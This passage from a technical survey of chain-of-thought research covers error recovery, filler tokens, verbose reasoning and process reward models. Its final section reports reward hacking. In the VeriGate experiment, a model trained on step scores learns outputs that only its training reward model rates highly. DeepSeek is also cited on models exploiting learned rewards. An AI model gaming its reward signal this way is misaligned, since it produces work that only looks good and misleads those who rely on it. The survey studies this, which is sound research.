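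In a follow-up experiment, they took a model's finished, correct solution and removed the sentences that announced the answer. In one version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They gave the model each version as its first step, followed by "Alternatively", and let it continue. Changing the remaining mentions lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

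Here the edit clearly caused the drop, but the text was a complete solution rather than an ordinary first step. The edit changed the right answer in the text to a wrong one, so a model that only copied the answer would produce much the same result. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only about 1,100 tokens after the changed text, very little for a competition problem, so it probably did not solve the problem again.

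The team also built a better benchmark from real bad starts. They collected first steps by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that led to wrong answers, and kept those from which neither that model nor its 14-billion-parameter relative recovered. This left 53 problems, with bad starts averaging 1,355 tokens. Eight open reasoning models then tried each problem with and without the bad start already in their traces.

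Seven of the eight models did worse with a bad start, by 3.7 to 11.4 points. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected and solved 47.2% of the problems. With 53 problems, a drop of 3.7 points is only about two problems, but nearly all the differences are in the same direction. All the models also wrote more when they had a bad start.

These losses are far smaller than the 40% gap in the correlation, even though the team had chosen bad starts that were hard to recover from. Much of that gap must therefore reflect which problems and attempts were already difficult. Still, the losses show that a long, plausible wrong start can mislead models that a single false sentence would not.

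### Inserted mistakes and a model's own

Studies that insert errors may overstate how well models correct themselves. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began the reasoning traces of four models with a simple arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. On GSM8K, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the mistake in less than 6% of cases. In 55 to 78% of cases, the mistake led to a wrong conclusion in the trace, but the model's final answer was right. In one example, the trace ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

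This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the content of a trace is irrelevant. The models could have ignored their traces and solved the problem again while writing their answers, which takes only a few lines for GSM8K. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question at that point, leaving only the corrupted trace. The models still corrected the mistake in some cases, so they must have been getting useful information from the trace despite its error.

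The team also found a pattern of internal activity that seems to control this kind of repair. They averaged the models' internal states during correct answers that followed a corrupted trace, did the same for correct answers that followed a sound trace, and took the difference. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's internal state raised its accuracy on the corrupted GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On problems with no inserted mistake, adding it usually changed accuracy by no more than a few points.

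Models rarely repaired their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues put the rate at 1.9% or less, but that is a share of all problems, including those where the trace was right. Of the GSM8K traces that reached a wrong conclusion without interference, between 5% and 11% led to a right answer. Repair rates differ between inserted mistakes and the model's own partly because many inserted mistakes are in problems the model could easily solve, while its own are mostly in problems it finds difficult.

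Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to close this gap by training. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained deliberate mistakes, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. For example, a solution might give 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, followed by an admission that this is wrong and the correct sum, 96,252. They trained the models to predict the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

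Compared with training on clean solutions, this added less than 5 points in multiplication. In sudoku, it added about 10 points for two of the models and nothing for the third. The models had learned to correct the inserted mistakes but not their own:

| Model and task | Noticed inserted mistakes | Noticed natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
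| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The natural mistakes came from the versions trained on clean solutions. Even in multiplication, where Qwen2.5 detected most of them, it corrected only 40%. Sometimes it wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong number.

In multiplication, the program that generated the inserted mistakes could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural mistakes exactly. But it inserted mistakes in random places, including sums the model would have got right, while natural mistakes occur where the model's own calculation fails. When the model redoes that calculation, it is likely to fail in the same way. The repair rate r in the formula is therefore not a fixed property of a model, and a rate measured on inserted mistakes is probably too high for natural ones.

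### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) separated these two causes in four models that were not trained to write long reasoning traces. The models solved school and competition mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace. Theron used only problems that a model solved some of the time, which are a much harder test of recovery than problems every model can solve.

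At the step with the first error, the models' average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Using their confidence scores to distinguish wrong steps from right ones worked little or no better than chance.

Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The lower number raised by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points the share of errors that the models corrected. The models could thus repair some errors they hadn't noticed, but even when explicitly told to rethink, they corrected at most 38.5%.

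Misplaced doubt did comparable damage. When Theron put the low number after a correct step, models abandoned sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points. This limits how far a habit of checking can help on its own, because the same words of doubt that help after a wrong step can hurt after a correct one.

### Removing failed attempts

If models can't fully recover from their mistakes, deleting the mistakes should help. Feng, Kempe and colleagues tested this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), using wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems, 80 by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided each reasoning trace into branches and marked those that the model had abandoned. The original model then continued from the end of a failed branch eight times with the branch left in, eight times with it deleted,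 and eight times with a short summary in its place.

| Model and branch | Failed branch kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a branch of reasoning that the model had already abandoned raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts continue to influence a model after it has switched to another approach.

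The choice of traces probably exaggerates the effect. Every trace had ended in a wrong answer, so keeping more of it also keeps more of whatever caused the error. Deleting an equally long branch that the model had not abandoned would have shown how much of the gain comes from going back to an earlier point. An abandoned branch also may not contain an invalid step, since a model can drop a sound approach because it looks too long.

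The summaries help rule out length as the explanation. Replacing the first failed branch in gpt-oss-120b's traces with a short summary removed most of the text but gave almost none of the benefit of deletion. A brief reminder of the failed idea seems to have been enough to hurt the model's performance. In the other three rows, the summary worked nearly as well as deletion, so the details of the failed attempt may have done more harm than the idea behind it.

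Feng and colleagues also found that, in all ten models they studied, traces with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right than other traces for the same problem. When they sampled 64 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem and chose the one with the smallest share, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random choice. Choosing among finished solutions shows only that the measure predicts success, though they describe the result as causal evidence. The deletions are better evidence for a causal effect.

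### Supplying correct intermediate results

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite intervention, giving a model correct information, in *Classroom Final Exam*. They collected 449 university problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering, along with the instructors' solutions. For the 196 problems that Gemini 3 Flash failed, they divided each solution into short questions with checkable answers. They then added some of this material to the prompt and asked for the final answer again.

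In one problem, a heavy block of mass M slides at speed v₀ toward a light puck of mass m, which is at rest a distance L from a wall. The puck bounces back and forth between them until the block stops, and the task is to find how close the block gets to the wall. The answer is L√(m/M). A useful intermediate question would be how fast the puck is moving when the block stops. The puck has all the energy at that point, so its speed is v₀√(M/m).

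Gao and colleagues compared four kinds of help:

- all the questions up to a certain point, with their answers
- the same questions without answers
- one question with its answer
- one question without its answer.

The model did consistently better with questions and answers than with the questions alone. One question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series of questions without answers, while a single question without its answer helped little. Adding the answers helped most around the middle of a solution, where a step often combines several earlier results.

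The model could do most individual steps. Its accuracy was usually 80 to 90% when it was given the problem, the earlier questions and answers, and the next question to answer. But the instructors' solutions to the text problems it failed had about 11 steps on average. If errors are independent and the model corrects none of them, that accuracy per step would produce a right answer to an 11-step problem only 9 to 31% of the time.

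These results fit the storage explanation well. Like the Python plans that Sprague and colleagues tested, a list of the right questions leaves out the values that later steps need. But supplying the answers also solves part of the problem for the model, and the answers near the end nearly give away the result. Supplying a wrong value in the same place would be a useful control, because a model that benefits only from the form of a worked step should gain just as much from a false one.

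## Meaningful steps compared with filler text and longer wording

Written reasoning steps do more than give a model extra computation. Meaningless text of the same length, such as a row of dots, also adds computation and helps some recent models, but much less than written steps do. Wording the same reasoning at greater length adds little.

The likely reason is that a written result lets a model do more steps in sequence, while a filler dot only lets it do more work in parallel.

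### Serial and parallel computation

Suppose five people, A to E, stand in a row and receive instructions for changing places. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4 means the new row starts with the person now in position 2, followed by the person now in position 3, and so on.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 3 1 2 4 5 | A B C E D |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | D E C B A |
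| 2 1 3 4 5 | E D C B A |

Counting the instructions that begin with 5 is parallel work because many helpers could each check one instruction at the same time. Finding the last row is serial work because each row depends on the one before. Helpers could save time by merging neighboring instructions in pairs and then merging the results. But 1,024 instructions would still take ten rounds, and a longer list would take more.

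Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in the text in parallel. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. Once the model has written B C A E D, it can use all its layers again to apply the next instruction. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can therefore pass information through up to L(T + 1) layers in sequence. If those tokens are all dots, the limit is still L, because a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed. For a 4-layer model that writes 100 tokens, the limit is 404 layers with written steps and 4 with dots.

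Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on chains of permutations like this one. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. Models that wrote a trace of the intermediate arrangements could solve the task, even when every token of the trace had to be right.

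Training on traces also gives a model more information about the task. To separate this from the benefit of writing, the team trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to write them down and read them back. These models always did worse than those that wrote traces on the three tasks thought to be serial, especially when they had few layers. They did well on addition modulo 7, which can be done in parallel, unless the list was long.

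### What the theory proves

TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that produce no reasoning trace inside this class. If a standard but unproved conjecture is true, composing long chains of permutations of five objects lies outside it.

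Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power written tokens add. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, did the same for blank tokens. For an input of length n:

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Blanks, up to a polynomial number | Exactly the problems in TC⁰ |
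| About log n written tokens | At most slightly more than with none |
| About n written tokens | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including permutation chains |
| A polynomial number of written tokens | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results concern slightly idealized transformers and very long inputs. They describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting.

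The proof by Li and colleagues depends on the content of the reasoning trace, although they set out to explain why its form might matter as much, citing the earlier finding that invalid examples in a prompt still help. In the proof, each written token is the correct output of one gate in a circuit, and later tokens depend on it. Replacing these tokens with random ones would destroy the result, even though the number of passes through the model would stay the same.

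On serial problems, the model gets the extra sequential steps by storing results, so extra computation and stored content are not really rival explanations. But in theory, the stored results could be in a private code instead of readable English and work just as well.

### What dots can do after training

Dots can still help with problems that a model can split into many independent parts. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a task called 3SUM. The model has to say whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every column, modulo 10. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

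A model could solve this by using a separate dot for each pair. At one dot it adds 75 and 22 to get 97, and in the next layer it looks for 13, the entry that cancels 97. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model can work on all the pairs at once.

The team trained a 4-layer model with 34 million parameters. With six entries of three digits each, it could learn the task with or without dots. With twelve entries, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, although the version without dots trained for five times as long. A related task was to count pairs that cancel, with their digits shifted to disguise them. The best runs reached 95.1% with a written trace, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. The filler here was the input repeated, with dots in between.

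This is the best case for filler, and it depended on a particular kind of training. Half the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written sums of every pair. When the team trained only on dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as with no filler. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach the model to use dots either, in eight runs out of nine. The model thus learned to use meaningless tokens from examples of valid steps, and only when those steps could run in parallel. (In Valle and Reid's bracket tasks, where models trained on dots never saw written steps, dots did worse than no trace.)

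Pause tokens, a variation on this idea, are special tokens added to a model's vocabulary to give it more time before it answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, which found gains on a range of tests when models had pause tokens throughout pretraining, but mixed results when the tokens first appeared in fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that training can turn blocks of filler tokens into an effective workspace.

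### Filler in recent large models

In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Kshitij Sachan found that filler text did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Ryan Greenblatt later found that it does help several newer models, without special training. In one of his tests, which Brauer and colleagues cite, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. Repeating the question also helped in his tests, but a repeated question has meaning, so that result is weaker evidence that extra computation alone helps.

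Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately, either with nothing before the answer or after the numbers from 1 to 100. These are six of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic, nothing → counting | Multiplication, nothing → counting |
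|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. But the team could not directly insert the filler into that model's answers, and this may have biased which answers were counted.

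The kind of filler also mattered, although none of it carried information about the problem. With ten examples in the prompt, Fibonacci numbers slightly raised Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication. Lists of animals or colors cut it to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. For Qwen3-235B, the fillers that did the most harm with no examples helped the most with ten. If extra computation were all that mattered, fillers of equal length should have had similar effects.

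In one test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B from using the question or any other earlier text while it processed the filler, and its multiplication still improved. That gain can't have come from extra computation on the question, so filler may sometimes help just by changing how the model processes its prompt.

On other tasks, models clearly do use filler to work on the problem. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer:

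| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter from a name that the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question did not help. The team also found the intermediate values in the models' internal states at the filler positions. To check whether DeepSeek V3 used these values, they paired similar equation problems and replaced the model's states at the filler dots in one problem with its states from the other. The answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the other problem's answer.

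The computation over this filler still looks parallel. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations after 25 dots, the intermediate values appeared layer by layer in the same order as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The comparison is visual and covers only one task. The large gain doesn't contradict the theory, because the equations took only about four steps and these can fit within the model's roughly 60 layers. A chain of hundreds of steps would be a harder test.

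Baherwani and colleagues note that filler helps much less than written reasoning on the same problems. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better, but neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning produced a lasting advantage over answering without it.

### Short and long answers with the same plan

Dots are an extreme case because they remove all the content. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) kept the reasoning much the same and varied the number of words.

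Models write more when they are struggling, so comparing a model's short and long answers directly would be misleading. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the correlation between trace length and accuracy was −0.25. Wang and Reid therefore had each of 25 models answer the same question many times, and looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A judge model compared the plans with all the numbers hidden. Both traces in each pair were the model's own unedited output.

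The table shows how much more accurate the longer answers were on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging as a check.

| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason at length | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

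For the independently trained models, which include Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss, at least 50% more tokens made almost no difference (a change of −0.005 as a fraction). The models wrote these tokens themselves, so unlike filler dots, the extra tokens also allowed more serial computation. But the shorter traces may already have allowed enough, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a model with too little serial computation.

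Longer answers did help the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, raising the 8-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score by 4.6 points. Other developers' models with the same base model, teacher model and training recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Some models without reasoning training also improved on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

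A model labeled what the extra words did, without knowing which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost. Checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common when a DeepSeek model's longer answer won, and checking was also more common when an independent reasoning model's longer answer won. This suggests that checks helped, though Wang and Reid did not test this by removing them. Two answers with the same plan can also differ in whether each step is valid, and if only one answer in a pair is right, the two must differ in something besides length.

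### Rewriting the same steps

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid controlled the content more tightly by rewriting traces. They used four models and eight tests. One problem is about a boy who has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The short version of the trace is

6 + 8 = 14
14 − 5 = 9
9 × 2 =

and the long version describes the same three operations in full sentences. They masked the numbers in both versions, so that the model couldn't copy the result, and had it complete the sentence "The answer is".

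Two methods, a judge model and a statistical classifier used only for mathematics, checked that each rewrite kept the original reasoning. The longer version did better according to at least one method in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and test. Requiring only one method to show a gain is a generous standard, and many of the differences could be due to chance. Typical gains were 1 to 4 points with the judge model. The classifier's estimates were three to four times larger because it accepted a different selection of rewrites.

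Results varied much more outside mathematics. The longer version raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on joining letters from several words, but lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6 points on tracking a coin through a series of flips. The effect also depended on which model wrote the longer traces. OLMo-2-7B gained 4.1 points on GSM8K from those written by Qwen3-32B, but only 0.6 from its own. Wang and Reid think better prose is part of the reason, although Qwen3-32B's traces were also longer than OLMo-2-7B's.

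They then masked every number more aggressively in four sets of mathematics problems, and the advantage of long traces grew by a median factor of 3.24. For Qwen3-4B on one set of word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. If long traces helped by displaying more numbers to copy, the advantage should have shrunk.

This is good evidence against copying, but it only weakly supports the value of long wording. Without numbers, the short version of the toy problem is a list of symbols, while the long one still describes buying, giving away and doubling. The gap may have widened mainly because masking removed nearly all the content of the short version. Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test, not a measure of the normal effect.

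An abstract for the conference version, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, describes a related test with quiz questions. Naming a person or thing in the trace raised the log-probability of that answer by 12 to 17 nats, making it at least 160,000 times as likely. It did not directly suppress competing answers. Longer wording helped when it brought up the right name and hurt when it didn't, so length alone can't explain the effect.

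### Filler in place of steps

Wang and Reid tested the effect of length directly, using correct solutions to GSM8K problems that were rewritten at several lengths and cut off before the final result. They gave six models a short version of about 19 words, a longer one of about 139 words, or the short version padded to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text.

| Model | Gain from padding the short version | Further gain from real steps of similar length |
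|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Filler text recovered none of the benefit of the longer reasoning steps for five models, but it gave Mistral-7B a statistically significant gain of 4.9 points, about a sixth of what that model gained from the longer steps. The paper's claim that filler of equal length recovered none of the benefit is therefore not true of every model. The filler was also much shorter than the longest version of the steps, which it was meant to match at about 285 words. The fair comparison is with the 139-word version, where real steps led to higher accuracy than filler for every model.

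Most of the benefit came from very few words. The 19-word version raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering immediately, depending on the model. In another test, compressing a model's own 300-word trace to about 27 words did not detectably reduce accuracy.

Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, models scored 9 to 34 points lower with a trace containing a wrong step than with no trace. A wrong step adds about as much text as a right one, so extra computation can't explain these losses. Reasoning models often correct their errors in writing, but the models in these tests had to answer immediately after reading the trace.

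Wang and Reid conclude that neither computation alone nor content alone explains the whole effect. Content accounts for most of the improvement, but good wording adds a little even when the facts and operations stay the same. They don't claim that computation contributes nothing, and their rewriting and filler experiments could not have shown that, because the models read text supplied by someone else and never had the chance to write down a result of their own and build on it.

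## Judging and rewarding individual steps

Wang and Reid found that one wrong step can lower accuracy, so identifying wrong steps should help. Developers use step labels either to choose the solution with the best step scores from many that a model writes for a problem, or to reward good steps during training. Choosing among solutions doesn't change what the model writes, as training does, so it can show only that valid steps are a sign of right answers.

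Scores for individual steps are useful for choosing among solutions. When used as rewards in addition to a check on the final answer, they usually raise accuracy by a few points, but they can ruin training if they replace that check.

### Choosing among 96 solutions

An early comparison by DeepMind found little difference between step labels and outcome labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and trained two reward models to score them. For one, the outcome reward model, they labeled every step in a solution as correct if the final answer was correct, and as incorrect otherwise.

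For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before that mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

In the chocolate trace that ends with 74 − 35 = 41, for example, an annotator would accept the step 32 + 42 = 74, but under outcome labeling it is marked incorrect because the final answer is wrong.

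To choose an answer, the team added up the scores of all the solutions that gave it:

total(a) = sum of score(y) over all solutions y whose answer is a.

Suppose a reward model scores eight solutions to a problem. Five give the answer 41, with scores of 0.2 each, and three give 39, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote selects 41, but a vote weighted by score selects 39, which totals 2.4 against 1.0 for 41.

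| Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models did much better than voting. They differed by about 9 of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The process reward model also started from the outcome model's parameters, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

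The outcome reward model had partly learned to check steps. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Perhaps checking the steps was the easiest way to predict the answer, since lucky right answers follow no pattern a model could learn. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K.

### 800,000 labels for harder problems

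OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps in GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset as positive, negative or neutral. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) gives an idea of the data. It analyzed solutions to 150 test problems and found 7.7 steps per solution, with errors in 11.2% of steps.

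The reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct. The score for a solution with T steps is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

If each step in an eight-step solution scores 0.98, the whole solution scores 0.85. If one step instead scores 0.2, the solution's score falls to 0.17. Longer solutions tend to get lower scores even when every step is sound.

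These were the results on 500 test problems when each method chose from 1,860 solutions per problem:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the relative gain over outcome supervision at about 8%, which is a difference of 5.8 percentage points.

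The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of label was not the only difference. To control for this, the team ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of training, with a large reward model replacing the human labelers. Step labels again produced better results. They may have mattered more here than on GSM8K because the problems were harder, or because the 1,860 solutions to choose from included more wrong ones that looked convincing.

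### What automatic labels measure

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. The best-known method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a step several times and checks the final answers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the principle: a step counts as reliable if its continuations often end correctly. If N continuations start from step t, the label is

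c_t = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N.

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its reward model to predict this percentage, whereas a human label is 0 or 1.

The percentage measures the chance of success from that point, not whether the step is valid. In the chocolate problem, every continuation from 45 − 6 = 39 would probably end with 39, so this invalid step would score 100%. If a model wrote 32 + 42 = 84 and then corrected itself in five of eight continuations, the false sum would score 63%. A valid step in a very hard problem could score zero because the model can't solve the rest.

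The label therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations. A model that is good at repairing errors will make wrong steps look better than they are.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a correct step in a way that hides this problem. It assumes that a solution reaches the right answer if all its steps are correct, and never does if any step is incorrect. Every step in a solution that reaches the right answer is therefore correct by definition. The iGSM model produced many right answers with invalid traces, which shows that this assumption can fail badly.

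*AutoPSV* (2024) takes less compute because it doesn't generate continuations. It trains a model on outcomes to estimate the chance of success after each step, and marks a step as wrong if the estimate drops sharply. The estimate still measures the chance of success rather than the step's validity, though a drop can help locate an error.

### Finding the error and choosing the answer

Human labels seem to teach models more about validity. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared step checkers on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that every step is correct. The scores are F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The two 7-billion-parameter checkers are versions of Qwen2.5-Math.

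| Step checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no extra training | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Fan and colleagues' method | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

On school problems, continuation labels were nearly as good as human ones, but on the hardest problem set they were almost useless. The two label sets contain different solutions, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap. SCAN, an improved version of the method that tries to remove errors from continuation labels, averaged 61.7 with a newer base model, compared with 56.5 for the checker trained on human labels.

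The last row is surprising because Fan and colleagues used no step labels. They had the model analyze a solution in writing, judge each step, and predict whether the final answer was right. GRPO rewarded only that last prediction, and about 3,200 solutions were enough for training. One solution, for example, claims that 0 raised to the power 5^6431564 is 1 because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A model that notices the rule is applied backwards is more likely to judge the answer correctly, so the reward also favors checking the step.

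Their mathematical argument uses D for whether the answer is right, Y for the true step labels, Z for the written analysis, and R for what the model has worked out before writing. If P_e is the error rate of its predictions about the answer, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here I is the information that the analysis carries about the step labels, and H and H_b measure uncertainty in bits. Suppose the model could only guess before writing the analysis (1 bit), is wrong 5% of the time afterwards (0.29 bits), and the step labels determine the answer (0 bits). The analysis must then contain at least 0.71 bits about the step labels. That information could be only that some step is wrong, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model can locate the error.

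This failure occurred with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got better at judging answers but worse at finding wrong steps as training continued. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its analysis before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them immediately.

However, better error detection did not lead to much better choices. The team had several methods choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five mathematics tests. A majority vote averaged 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. The new training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, but raised its score on this task only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A judge can choose the right answer by ranking one good solution above the bad ones, without knowing where each bad one fails.

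### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

Early evidence for rewarding steps during training was weaker than the evidence for using step scores to choose among solutions. Uesato and colleagues also used their reward models for training, by repeatedly fine-tuning the language model on the solutions or steps that scored highest. The final error rate was similar with the process reward model (12.9%) and the outcome reward model (12.7%). So was the share of correct answers that were reached with a wrong step, at 3.8% and 3.4% respectively.

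When DeepSeek described R1 in 2025, it listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A model trained against a learned reward will exploit its mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

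DeepSeek agreed that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, but argued that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation.

A reward model has to meet different requirements for ranking than for training. The solutions it ranks were written without regard to its weaknesses, but training pushes the language model toward any text that scores well, including text that only looks like good reasoning.

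Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this in *VeriGate*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using the product of step scores from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the reward instead of an answer check. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% when they rewarded only right answers. On GSM8K it was 31.2%, compared with 71.1%.

A second process reward model helped to show that the model trained on step scores had learned to produce outputs that the particular reward model used in training rated highly. Its outputs averaged 0.51 according to that reward model but only 0.03 according to the second. A model trained with the team's own method, described below, scored 0.20 and 0.14 and got about the same share of answers right.

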